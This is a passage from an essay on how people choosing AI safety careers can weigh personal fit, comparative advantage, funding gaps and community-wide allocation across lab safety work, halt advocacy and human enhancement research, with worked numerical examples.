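The spreads above describe people's actual performance, but a person choosing a job can only predict how well they will do. Research on hiring gives some idea of how accurate such predictions can be. Psychologists usually report accuracy as the correlation between applicants' scores on a test or interview and their later performance, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

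For years, the standard correlations for the best selection methods were around 0.5. In 2022 a group of industrial psychologists showed that many of these figures were too high. Employees who have passed a selection process tend to differ less than applicants do, which makes a test look less accurate than it is, so analysts had adjusted the correlations upwards. But they took the size of the adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of existing staff, most of whom hadn't been hired using the test being studied. The studies of existing staff made up about 80% of the total and needed little adjustment. Some specialists think the revision relied on too many judgment calls, but practitioners reported that the lower figures matched their experience better.

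The table gives the old and new correlations. The last column applies the new ones to a candidate for a complex job who scores two standard deviations above average.

| Method | Earlier correlation | Revised correlation | Expected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned questions, the same for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 1.32 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
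| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.18 |

If the score predicted perfectly, the candidate's fit would be 1.96. The expected figures are lower because part of any very high score is luck, or reflects something the job doesn't need. The estimate should therefore shrink towards the average, and it should shrink more when the evidence is weaker:

Expected fit = 1 + (correlation × score in standard deviations × spread of output)

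Suppose Ruth scores two standard deviations above average in a structured interview for safety research, and one below average in a similar interview for advocacy. At face value, her fits are 1.96 and 0.52, so she looks 3.8 times as good at research. After shrinking toward the average, they are 1.40 and 0.80, a ratio of 1.75, which is only a little above her threshold of 1.5. If both interviews had been unstructured, the ratio would be 1.3 and she should choose advocacy.

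Ruth's research record is probably better evidence than any interview. In the study of physicists, a scientist's first 20 or 50 papers predicted their later citation record reasonably well, though Daniel and Todd caution that this may be partly because old papers keep collecting citations. In mathematics, each additional point at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5% more citations later on. Compounded, a 20-point difference would mean about 2.4 times as many. The amount of relevant experience people have before being hired barely predicts their performance, with a correlation of about 0.07, so Ruth should look at what she achieved in her eight years rather than at the number of years.

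She knows much less about campaigning. She is a poor public speaker, but a campaign also needs people to draft bills and work on verification. She has tried neither, so her estimate of her fit for those tasks should stay close to 1. People who have worked in only one field may think they fit it far better than any other, partly because they have never collected the evidence that would show otherwise.

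A trial period could supply that evidence, although how well trials predict performance is uncertain. The older literature reported a correlation of 0.44 between job tryouts and job performance, but that figure came from a single technical report on the petroleum industry, and the psychologists who revised the other estimates lacked the information to check it. A trial also lets a person leave a job that goes badly and stay in one that goes unexpectedly well, so a small chance of an exceptional fit is worth testing for a few months even when it would not justify a permanent move.

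### Karnofsky's shortlist

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large funder of AI safety work and joined Anthropic in 2025, usually advises people to start by collecting options that all seem competitive, where it isn't obvious which would do the most good. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), co-written by Luc Brinkman, quotes his advice for choosing among them: "go with personal fit, go with the energy you feel to work on them".

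If a person's fit for two complex jobs rarely differs by more than a factor of two or three, as the evidence on output suggests, the shortlist should include every option whose credence times leverage is within about that factor of the best option's. Ruth's shortlist would then include both advocacy and the lab role, but Omar's would leave out advocacy if his options had equal leverage.

Leverage is so uncertain that almost any option can seem competitive, so the advice may amount to doing whatever one is good at. That is reasonable if a person has no idea which strategy has more leverage, since fit is then the only difference they can see, but less so if they haven't looked. An afternoon spent checking how many people already work on each strategy could reveal a larger difference than any in the tables above.

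Fit also can't make up for a harmful plan. Karnofsky thinks that people overestimate how reliably their actions do good, and that large-scale work on AI is only slightly more likely to help than harm. If Ruth's project speeds up a dangerous race, being twice as good at it doubles the harm. Brinkman's essay adds that a project can attract users, citations and funding while achieving nothing for safety. People commonly read these as signs of good fit, so Ruth could excel by every visible measure and still be wrong about her impact.

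The "energy" in Karnofsky's advice modestly predicts job performance. The match between a person's interests and a job correlates with performance at about 0.24, which makes it a slightly better predictor than an unstructured interview. It may matter more over a long career, because people who have to force themselves to work are more likely to give up.

Karnofsky also argues, in Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, that it is bad to rush into a mediocre fit, and better to build skills elsewhere and wait for a great one. When he wrote this, he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI that could automate scientific progress within about 15 years. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's much shorter timelines has much less time to wait.

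### Skills that people can learn

Some people object that this treats fit as fixed, when a determined person can learn most of what a job requires. On this view, Ruth is a poor campaigner mainly because she has spent eight years doing something else, and she should pick the strategy that matters most and become good at it.

The hiring research partly supports this. Scores on job knowledge tests have a correlation of about 0.40 with performance, higher than scores on tests of general mental ability, and people can improve their knowledge by studying. But the physicists' ability factor stayed constant over their careers, which suggests that decades of practice did not raise the impact of a typical paper. Those physicists were already established in their field, though, so the result is little evidence of how quickly a newcomer improves in the first two years.

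Learning helps more when more time is left. Suppose Ruth's fit for the lab role is 1.4 throughout, while her fit for advocacy is 0.8 for two years and 1.2 after that. Over two years she is 1.75 times as good in the lab, which is more than the 1.5 she needs to favor the lab. The ratio falls to exactly 1.5 over three years and 1.25 over ten, so advocacy is the better choice if she expects to have more than three years. She would probably also improve in the lab, in which case it would take longer for advocacy to become the better choice.

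Enhancement research is harder to enter from scratch. Ruth already trains large models, so she could move to statistical models of genetic data fairly quickly, but learning to edit genes safely would take her years. If she has decades, a low fit today for any of the three strategies should matter little, and her choice depends mostly on credence and leverage. If she has only two or three years, she should mostly treat her present skills as fixed.

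## Comparative advantage when other people respond

So far, Ruth has assumed in her calculations that everyone else's job stays the same. In practice, if she turns down the safety team, the company will hire somebody else, who will leave another post empty. When people in a community notice and adjust to such moves, the group can sometimes achieve more by giving someone a job that looks wrong for them.

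### Carlie and Dave

Benjamin Todd set out the standard example in 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* (2018). Carlie and Dave are each choosing between research and outreach, and the table shows the impact each would have in either role.

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If each role has room for both of them, both should do outreach, for a total of 11. Each picks the job in which they would do more, without needing to know the other's choice.

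Todd then adds the most extreme form of crowding, where each role needs one person and a second adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they produce 8 units. If they swap, they produce 6. So Dave should do research, even though he would produce four times as much in outreach and Carlie is twice as good a researcher. One of them has to leave outreach, which loses 3 units if it is Dave and 5 if it is Carlie.

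Outreach is still Dave's single-player advantage, but research is his comparative advantage. An adviser who looked only at personal fit would also wrongly send him to outreach, because he is 57% as productive as Carlie in outreach and 50% as productive in research.

In real jobs, a second person usually still adds some value. Todd gets the same result from a less extreme assumption, that the value of each role is the square root of the talent in it. With the talents in the table, Carlie in outreach and Dave in research then produce 3.6 units, compared with 3.4 if they swap and 3.3 if both do outreach. But Todd is unsure how much this matters in a large group, where one more worker barely changes the value of the next. The 600th person in technical research probably won't change the value of the 601st much, though the 25th person in enhancement research might make a difference to the value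 of the 26th.

### When the two kinds of advantage come apart

Dave's situation can arise only if there is crowding or the roles depend on each other in some other way. Halt advocates expect crowding in their own work. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour guess that ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of winning an international ban on superintelligence with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. If the chance without that money is close to zero, the first $50 million a year adds 0.2 percentage points per million dollars, and the next $450 million adds only about 0.04. A campaign's guesses in a request for funds deserve little trust as forecasts, but the decline is plausible because a campaign can take its cheapest opportunities first.

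People must also respond to each other's choices. If Dave is going to do outreach regardless, Carlie would add nothing there and 2 units in research, so she should do research, even though the ideal arrangement is the reverse. In a market, prices would push them towards the right jobs, but people trying to do good have no such prices and have to rely on hearing what others need and being willing to act on it.

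The last condition is a mismatch between the skills people have and the skills the group needs. Suppose a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff. If half its members are best suited to each role, everyone can do the work that suits them best, but if 70% are best suited to research, some of them should move to operations. A mismatch can arise even when everyone has the same abilities. If two people would each produce 7 units in outreach and 2 in research, but outreach needs only one of them, the other should do research.

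### One post for each strategy

Suppose a small group can fund one post in each of the three strategies, and a second person in any post adds nothing. The table shows the impact each of three hypothetical people would have in each post. The numbers already combine credence, leverage and fit, and all three accept them.

| Person | Halt advocacy | Enhancement research | Lab role |
|---|---|---|---|
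| Ana | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Chen | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If each person chose alone, all three would take the lab role, and the group would achieve 10 at most. The best assignment puts Ana in advocacy, Ben in the lab and Chen in enhancement, for a total of 20. Ana is the strongest candidate for every role, but her lead over Ben is 6 units in advocacy and only 4 in the lab, so the group should put her in advocacy.

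Now suppose a halt starts to look much less attainable, and the group cuts every number in the advocacy column to a tenth of its value. Ana's lead over Ben in advocacy shrinks to 0.6 units, while her lead in the lab is still 4. The best assignment now has Ana in the lab, Ben in advocacy and Chen in enhancement, for a total of 15.3. Ana and Ben have swapped jobs although nobody's abilities have changed.

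A much smaller cut would have had the same effect. When advocacy keeps two-thirds of its value, Ana's lead in advocacy is 4 units, the same as in the lab, and below that point she and Ben should swap. If the original numbers assumed Ruth's 15% credence that a halt is attainable, the assignment would change once that credence fell below 10%. So a person can't work out their comparative advantage by comparing skills without also judging what will work.

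Assigning Ben to advocacy depends on the assumption that a second person in the lab adds nothing. He would contribute 0.3 units in advocacy, but 0.6 in the lab if a second lab worker were worth even a tenth as much as the first. In that case, the group should leave the advocacy post empty.

### A halt buys the time that enhancement needs

The table also treats the strategies as separate, so the group can add up their results. But enhancement needs decades, which a halt could provide. Unless AI progress is slow for some other reason, the two strategies are what economists call complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

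Suppose there is a 5% chance of a halt that lasts long enough, and a 20% chance that enhanced researchers would then solve alignment. The chance of success by this route is the product of the two, or 1%. Enhancement research that raised the 20% to 30% would add half a percentage point. If advocates had already raised the chance of a long halt to 20%, the same research would add two points.

Advocacy for a halt depends much less on enhancement, because a halt would also give ordinary alignment researchers more time and so would be worth winning even if nobody were ever enhanced. But enhancement may need to start before the halt is won. For children to start research by the end of a halt lasting from 2030 to 2050, they would have to be conceived by 2027, three years before it began.

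This link changes how Ana, Ben and Chen should respond to bad news. If a halt becomes a tenth as likely, and enhancement is useless without one, the values in the enhancement column should fall to a tenth too. Chen would then add 0.5 units in enhancement, and Ben 0.3 in advocacy. If extra lab workers keep a tenth of their usual value, each of the three would add 0.6 in the lab, so all three should work there. But advocacy can also lose its value because governments are about to agree to a halt without further advocacy. Enhancement would then be worth more, and Chen should stay in it.

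Whether results add or multiply can change who should do which job. If the value of Carlie and Dave's work were research multiplied by outreach, the original arrangement would produce 7 × 1 = 7 and the swap would produce 2 × 4 = 8. When results add, the group should compare how much output each person would lose by leaving outreach, and Dave would lose less, so he should do the research. When results multiply, it should compare ratios. Dave is four times as good at outreach as at research and Carlie only three and a half times, so Carlie should do the research. In his appendix, Todd also tries multiplication, but he gives Dave 3 for outreach rather than 4, so the original arrangement still produces more, 7 against 6.

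### People who disagree

Unlike Ana, Ben and Chen, people in AI safety do not share one table, and 80,000 Hours concedes that people who radically disagree about what is best will probably ignore each other's choices. A lab manager who agrees with Amodei that a halt is infeasible and undesirable will not send a researcher to the halt campaign, even if the campaign is short of staff.

People can still adjust to someone whose choice is fixed. Suppose Ana thinks a halt is hopeless and takes the lab post whatever the others do. By the original table, Ben should then choose advocacy and Chen enhancement, for a total of 18 instead of 20. They only need to know that Ana won't change her choice; she doesn't have to agree with them or even notice them.

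For the same reason, Ruth should expect people who share her strategy to respond more to her choice than people who pursue other strategies. Another safety researcher may well fill a safety team post that she turns down, but a halt advocate who thinks enhancement pointless will not replace her in enhancement research. So comparative advantage should be a better guide to dividing the work within each strategy than to choosing between strategies. People like Ruth are the exception, because they think several strategies worthwhile and could join any of them.

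People who disagree can sometimes make a bargain instead. Suppose Leila, a machine-learning researcher, values a unit of halt advocacy at 4 and a unit of lab work at 1, while Tom, a lobbyist, values them the other way round. Each can do 3 units of work in the field they trained for or 1 unit in the other. If Leila campaigns and Tom does research, as their beliefs suggest, each values the combined result at 5. If they agree that Leila will work in the lab and Tom will campaign, each values it at 15.

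However, Leila and Tom could each do slightly better by breaking the agreement. If Leila joined Tom in the campaign, she would value their 4 units of advocacy at 16. Tom has the same incentive to break it, and careers are hard to reverse. If Tom went back to research after five years, Leila would have spent those years becoming an expert in work she thinks matters little. Suitable pairs must find each other, and people may work less well on a plan they rank second. The agreement also assumes that each thinks the other's work does at least some good.

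### Why the idea can mislead

Ben West's *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you’re best at* (2022) argues that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. While hiring for the Centre for Effective Altruism, West kept meeting candidates who reasoned roughly that, because they were the best in the world at tuning their employer's obscure database and no charity needed that skill, they should stay in their jobs and leave charity work to others. They had considered their own skills without asking what anybody needed. A slightly below-average graphic designer may do more good at an organisation that badly needs one than the world's best database expert does elsewhere.

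West's other point applies even to people who understand comparative advantage. Dave knew Carlie's numbers, but a real applicant seldom knows who else has applied. Only the hiring manager can compare the candidates, so someone who doesn't apply, to leave room for a better candidate, is guessing that one exists. West therefore advises people to apply and let the employer decide.

A software engineer who read West's post found that applications gave useful evidence about their comparative advantage. They thought engineering was their stronger skill, but they had little luck with engineering jobs in the community and kept winning small prizes in its writing contests. The community had plenty of good engineers and perhaps fewer good writers.

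West allows an exception for two friends who are the only candidates for the same two jobs. Todd was once in nearly that position, when he and someone called Matt were both deciding whether to run 80,000 Hours or take a well-paid job and donate to it. They judged that Todd would be the better manager and Matt would earn more, so the best arrangement was for Todd to run it and Matt to fund it, even though Todd, considered alone, might have done more good by earning.

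Todd's advice is close to West's for most people. He suggests ranking jobs by single-player advantage, then adjusting the ranking more when the evidence about other people is better. Neither method shows which strategy needs Ruth most. Applying to the company would show whether she is better than the other applicants, but not whether the company needs her more than the genome researchers do.

### What employers and surveys can reveal

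Todd recommends asking hiring managers how much a candidate would achieve in the job, how much the next-best person would achieve, and what the other candidates would do if not hired. A candidate can put a number on the answers by asking how large an annual donation the organisation would accept in place of their work.

Suppose the safety team values Ruth at $500,000 a year and the runner-up at $400,000, while an enhancement group values her at $300,000 and its own runner-up at $100,000. She would add $100,000 over the runner-up at the company and $200,000 in enhancement, so enhancement is better if we ignore what the runners-up would do otherwise. But suppose the company's runner-up would otherwise do safety research worth $150,000 at a non-profit, and the enhancement group's runner-up would leave the field. Then the three of them produce $750,000 of value with Ruth at the company and $700,000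 with her in enhancement, so the company is better.

These figures are only as accurate as the managers' judgement. A rich company might ask for an enormous donation in place of a good researcher, partly because the researcher helps it make money. A dollar may also do far more good at one organisation than at another. Todd tells readers to adjust for this, but doing so brings back most of the uncertainty about credence and leverage.

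Surveys can give a broader picture. When Todd wrote, 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations every year about the skills they most needed, but it had no matching survey of the skills that community members already had. People tended to judge that supply by looking at their friends. Someone whose friends are all brilliant programmers may conclude that programming is not their comparative advantage, even if the wider community is short of programmers.

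Shortages also change while people train for them. In technical research, training fellowships for newcomers expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, several times the number who already work in the field. Organisations lack experienced researchers who can work without supervision and train newcomers. Ruth's eight years therefore matter more than they would if juniors were scarce. Governance groups seem to need people who understand both policy and the technology, but they publish much less about whom they want to hire.

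### Where people and money are now

In September 2025, 68 organisations employed about 620 people on technical AI safety, and another 45 employed about 490 on governance, policy and advocacy. The table separates out four groups that campaign for a halt: PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the advocacy staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| Kind of work | People in 2025 | Some known sums of money |
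|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | about 620, some 90 of them at AI companies | $351 million from the largest funder in 2025, including security and field-building |
| Governance, policy and other advocacy | about 445 | no separate figure |
| Halt advocacy | about 45 at four groups | under $600,000 for PauseAI in its first three years |
| Enhancement research | outside these counts | $2–4 million planned for one funding round in 2026 |

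The headcounts are rough estimates from web searches and organisations' own sites. They list 10 people at one research centre, but a member put the true number at about 18. They list 25 at another, where a staff member thought that perhaps a quarter worked on the risks of advanced AI. They also omit many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do safety research without calling it that.

The figure of 90 for the companies is probably much too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. That is many more than the 45 halt advocates, though still few compared with the staff who make the systems more powerful.

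Some advocacy teams are tiny. Fewer than 15 people produced all of ControlAI's results in 2025. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026) reports that about three full-time advisers persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk in sixteen months. In the United States, roughly one staff member briefed 18 members of Congress in person, and more than 90 congressional offices, in five months. Miotti and colleagues add that the campaigner who set off the Canadian hearings had no previous policy experience. Ruth may therefore be too pessimistic about her prospects as an advocate. But the British statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is easier to support than a halt. Later recruits may also find that the willing legislators have already signed.

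The best current source on AI safety funding is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for funding public projects. Its entries add up to roughly $570 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. The increase is real, but the totals are imprecise because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, with a billion dollars that it is allocating to catastrophic risks in general.

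The bulletin sorts money by funder rather than by strategy, so anyone looking for gaps has to examine individual grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists most of the $34 million it recommended that year. The fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, most of it conditional on matching donations. ControlAI and PauseAI are not on the list, but the list is incomplete and they may not have applied. The fund also planned a separate round of $2–4 million in 2026 for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which probably includes projects unrelated to AI. Even if all of it went to enhancement research, it would be about 0.1–0.2% of the year's expected total.

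Anyone who wants to look further can use Trace, a public database that covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003. *Announcing Trace* explains that users can search by organisation or funder and break the totals down by cause. The database labels estimated figures, some of which are large. It lists $47 million of lifetime grants for one fund but itemises only 9% of that.

Enhancement may also attract more money and people soon. Manifund reports that Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making system, expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen, who all favour enhancement. By 1 November it had published no results. A person who retrains for two years to fill a gap in enhancement could find that it has already been funded and staffed.

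These counts don't show how many people each strategy should have. Technical safety may need ten times as many people as halt advocacy if it has many more separate problems to solve. The counts are more useful for showing what a strategy lacks. PauseAI and ControlAI both say that a lack of money limits their work. If an advocacy group can pay for only one campaigner and already has two good applicants, Ruth would add little by applying too.

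She might do more by paying for the second. Todd gives an example with 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each Carlie can either do 3 units of charity work or earn $4 to donate. Each Dave can either do 1 unit or earn $2. Employing a charity worker costs $2. The best plan is for all the Daves to earn, although they earn half as much as the Carlies would, because their $60 pays for all 30 Carlies to do 90 units of work. If 20 Carlies earned instead, their $80 would pay for the other 10 Carlies and the 30 Daves, who would do only 60 units.

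Ruth could take the lab role and donate part of her salary to groups advocating a halt. PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, according to a funding appeal by Joseph Miller, so a few well-paid researchers could support a national campaign between them. But some groups would turn the money down. The Astralis Foundation, for example, which funds AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

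## What allocation each rule produces

A rule that works well for one person can go badly when many people follow it. If everyone in Ruth's community shared her estimates and joined the strategy with the best odds, they would all become halt advocates, and nobody would be left to test AI models for cheating. The portfolio approach starts with the distribution of people across strategies that the community as a whole should want.

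### How the portfolio approach developed

Early in 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* what portfolio of work the field would want. He compared kinds of work by multiplying the ratio of their odds by the ratio of their leverage. Omar's break-even ratio is the same comparison. One person can use it to judge which of two jobs is worth more at present, but it doesn't determine how many people should take each.

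In another talk, Cotton-Barratt (2017) described four scenarios for when radically transformative AI might arrive: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in 25 to 60 years, and after more than 60 years. If it arrives within 10 years, only people who are already well placed can do much, because there is no time to take a doctorate first. With 10 to 25 years, people can build careers and academic fields. With more than 25 years, solid foundations matter more than speed, and beyond 60 years the best plan is probably to build institutions that will help later generations deal with problems nobody can foresee. Cotton-Barratt thought most reasonable people gave some probability to all four scenarios.

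He rejected doing whatever seems good on every timeline, since people may notice the best opportunities only when they picture a specific situation. He preferred multiplying each scenario's likelihood by its leverage to preparing for the likeliest scenario. He conceded that this calculation should "in theory" lead people to the right jobs if everyone did it properly and updated as others acted. But leverage changes as people take the best opportunities, so he wanted the community to discuss probabilities, leverage and diminishing returns together and form a rough picture of the ideal portfolio. Each person could then ask where the community deviates from it and which deviations they are well placed to correct. Most projects would still aim at one main scenario, so the portfolio's variety would come from different people doing different things.

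Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, applied the idea to technical work. Researchers can't yet examine the future systems they want to make safe, so every team relies on assumptions, for example about how closely those systems will resemble today's. Teams that expect a close resemblance will mostly run experiments on current systems, while others will do more theory. Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but combined assumptions that no other group was exploring. The institute has since moved to a different part of the portfolio and now campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

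Coverage is easier to judge than expected value because nobody has to put a probability on each assumption. But it is little help in deciding how many people should work on each one. An assumption with a 2% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance both count as gaps if nobody is working on them, and once each has a team, coverage gives the next recruit no basis for choosing between them.

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends listing the opportunities good enough for the community to want somebody in them, working out the best allocation of people over the list, and then doing whatever moves the community towards that allocation over the coming years. In a fully responsive community, people would swap into any job on the list when somebody else could do theirs better. 80,000 Hours accepts that many worthwhile swaps won't happen, but thinks the approach is still useful when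 people respond only partly to one another.

80,000 Hours guesses that in a community that agrees perfectly about its priorities, 40% of people should work on the top problem and 23% on the next one or two. It would have 12% research priorities, 15% try neglected problems that might later turn out to matter, and 10% do work with a high chance of success. It warns that any of these figures could easily change by ten points or more. The figures are for whole causes, such as AI and global health, so they don't directly show how many people should work in AI labs and how many should advocate a halt.

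Part of that spread consists of people exploring areas to learn how promising they are. Someone choosing alone benefits from a discovery only if it changes their own plans, but a community can send hundreds of people to a promising area that one member found. 80,000 Hours would put 5–30% of a community's resources into exploration, which is 150 to 900 people out of 3,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord has more recently applied portfolio thinking to timing. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he argues for "broad timelines", meaning that people should spread their probability over many years because well-informed forecasters disagree so much. Even Kokotajlo, who expects AI soon, spreads his probability widely. By Ord's reading, a forecast Kokotajlo made before this summer gives a 28% chance of AI as good as top experts during the current US presidential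 term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A community that prepared only for the most likely term would be preparing for a scenario that Kokotajlo thinks probably won't happen.

Ord puts about a one in five chance on transformative AI arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would have if that time were guaranteed. He suspects that people in AI safety are betting on an early arrival rather than just hedging against it, and so neglect slow work such as founding a research field. One of his readers replied that AI safety does too much alignment research and too little to lengthen timelines, so people who agree to think in portfolios can still disagree about what is missing.

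### Why crowding makes a spread worthwhile

Krakovna warned against relying on a single strategy. Investors diversify partly because a mixture of shares gives a steadier return, but that reason doesn't apply to preventing a single catastrophe. A 20% chance of survival is equally safe whether it comes from one strategy or two. Ord says a common mistake in planning for AI is to choose a plan that minimises regret when another would have more impact.

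Suppose each lab worker adds 0.02 percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe and each halt advocate adds 0.01, regardless of how many others do the same work. A hundred people in labs add 2 points, while fifty in each role add 1.5. The even split therefore gives up half a point, though the community would regret it less if lab work turned out to be useless.

Crowding is what makes a spread worthwhile, and the best shares depend on how strong it is. A simple assumption is that each doubling of a strategy's staff adds the same amount of value, so that value grows with the logarithm of the number of people. Let the weight *w* of a strategy be the credence in its scenario times the leverage of work there, with leverage now measured per doubling of staff. If *n* is the number of people in each strategy, the community should maximise

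Total value = w₁ log n₁ + w₂ log n₂ + w₃ log n₃

while keeping the total number of people fixed. One more person in a strategy adds about *w/n*. If this were higher for halt advocacy than for lab work, the community could gain by moving somebody from a lab to a campaign. At the best allocation, *w/n* must therefore be the same everywhere, which means that

Share of people in a strategy = its weight ÷ the sum of all the weights

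When Omar gave advocacy four times the leverage of lab work, the lab role had the higher expected value by six to four. If he were the only person choosing, he should take the lab role. If that leverage is treated as the value of a doubling, then in a community of people with the same estimates, 60% should take lab roles and 40% should become advocates.

At the best allocation, one more person of typical ability adds the same amount in every strategy. A newcomer can then ignore credence and leverage and go wherever they fit best, as Karnofsky advises. In an unbalanced community, following the same advice could make the imbalance worse, because people tend to have experience in whatever their colleagues already do.

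Other assumptions about crowding give different shares. If crowding is slower, so that value grows with the square root of the number of people, the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, and weights of 60 and 40 give shares of 69% and 31%. ControlAI guesses that ten times the money would triple its chance of winning a ban, which is close to square-root growth. With no crowding, everyone should join the strategy with the highest weight.

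A person can also use the formula in reverse to find what they would have to believe for the present allocation to be right. By the previous section's rough counts, about 620 people work in technical safety and 45 in halt advocacy. Under logarithmic returns, that split is ideal only if technical safety has about 14 times the weight of halt advocacy. Under square-root returns, the required ratio is just under four.

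Ruth puts the probability of an attainable halt at 15% and of alignment at 10%. If doubling the staff were worth the same in both fields, she would need to be about 20 times as good at safety research as at advocacy to justify staying in research under logarithmic returns, or between five and six times as good under square-root returns. Hardly anyone is that much better at one than the other. But if doubling the staff achieved ten times as much in technical safety as in advocacy, because technical safety has more separate problems to solve, her threshold under logarithmic returns would fall to about two times, and the lab role would again be a reasonable choice.

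### One hundred people under four rules

Suppose 100 people must each choose between a lab role and halt advocacy. They are equally good at both, and the two strategies have equal leverage. Ninety of them assign a 30% probability to the scenario in which a halt works and 70% to the one in which lab work does. The other ten assign 90% to the halt scenario and 10% to the lab scenario. Their pooled credence, the average over all 100 people, is 36% for the halt scenario and 64% for the lab scenario.

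If all 100 people follow their own credences and ignore crowding, 90 go to the labs and 10 become advocates. If they adopt the pooled credence and still ignore crowding, all 100 go to the labs.

Now suppose everyone keeps their own credences but counts how many people are already in each strategy. The ten enthusiasts still choose advocacy. The other 90 want three advocates for every seven lab workers, so 20 of them join the ten advocates and 70 choose lab work. If everyone uses the pooled credence and takes account of crowding, 64 choose lab work and 36 choose advocacy.

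The table scores each result by the pooled weights, as 0.64 × ln(1 + lab workers) + 0.36 × ln(1 + advocates). Adding 1 keeps the score finite when a strategy has no people. Logarithmic scores are hard to interpret, so the last column shows how many people would achieve the same score if the community allocated them optimally.

| Rule | Lab | Halt | Score | Equivalent number of well-placed people |
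|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own credence, no crowding | 90 | 10 | 3.75 | 80 |
| Pooled credence, no crowding | 100 | 0 | 2.95 | 35 |
| Own credence, with crowding | 70 | 30 | 3.96 | 99 |
| Pooled credence, with crowding | 64 | 36 | 3.97 | 100 |
| Even split, ignoring all credences | 50 | 50 | 3.93 | 96 |

Accounting for how many people work on each strategy matters far more here than agreeing on probabilities. People who keep their own beliefs but account for crowding lose the equivalent of about one person out of 100. People who agree on the probabilities but ignore crowding lose the equivalent of 65, because they persuade the ten advocates to give up advocacy. Even an equal split, which needs no forecasts, does better than either rule that ignores crowding.

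An equal split works less well when the weights are further apart. If the community added enhancement research and the weights were 60% for lab work, 35% for a halt and 5% for enhancement, 100 people divided equally would achieve only as much as 75 people allocated well. So Krakovna's coverage test is a good substitute for probabilities when several assumptions are about equally plausible, but wasteful when it draws many people into an approach that is unlikely to work.

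The scores favour the pooled credence because they use it as the standard. If the ten enthusiasts' credences are the right standard instead, the four rules score 2.61, 0.46, 3.52 and 3.67, in the order of the table. The two rules that account for crowding are still well ahead, though pooling now helps more. If the majority's credences are the standard, those two rules practically tie at 4.01.

When a community is more evenly divided, disagreement can have much the same effect as accounting for crowding. Suppose 60 people hold the majority's view and 40 hold the enthusiasts'. If each follows their own credence and ignores crowding, 60 go to labs and 40 into advocacy. The pooled credence for a halt is 54%, so the ideal split is 46 in labs and 54 in advocacy, and the group loses the equivalent of only four people relative to that ideal. If they pooled their credences but still ignored crowding,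 they would all become advocates, and the score would fall from 3.90 under the 60–40 split to 2.49.

The advantage of counting the people in each strategy also depends on how early crowding begins. In the table, even the second person in a strategy adds less than the first. Suppose instead that crowding is slight until a strategy has about 100 people, so that value grows with log(1 + n/100). With the original pooled weights, the ideal split is then 92 and 8, but sending everybody to the labs scores within half a percent of it, so a community this small could almost ignore crowding.

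Cotton-Barratt's "in theory" claim is correct for the original example. If the 100 people chose one after another, each using the pooled weights and an up-to-date count, the first two would take lab roles, the third would become an advocate, and the hundredth would complete the split of 64 and 36. They would need accurate information about one another, but no central planner.

In practice, people choose at about the same time, using old information. Suppose 90 people work in labs, ten work in advocacy, and they all read a report showing that one more advocate would add over four times as much as the last lab worker does. If all 90 lab workers switch, there will be 100 advocates and no lab workers. The score will fall to 1.66, the worst result so far, and by the same reasoning they should all switch back after next year's report.

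They could avoid this by moving at random. If each lab worker had a 29% chance of switching, the community would almost always end up with between 28 and 44 advocates and would lose the equivalent of fewer than two people. Krakovna mentioned a similar idea for grants, in which funders would screen proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery. In simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members switched to a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always switched to the best one they knew of. Job-seekers who take a clearly better job, without insisting on the most valuable one, might also be less likely to move as a herd.

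### Models of divided scientific labour

Philosophers of science studied a similar problem long before anyone applied it to AI safety. In the 1920s and 1930s, geologists had what looked like strong proof that no force could move the continents. A few kept working on continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be real. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that science was better off for having this minority, even if they were unreasonable given the evidence at the time.

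Kitcher imagined a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so each chemist uses X-rays. But only model-building could have found the structure, so they never succeed.

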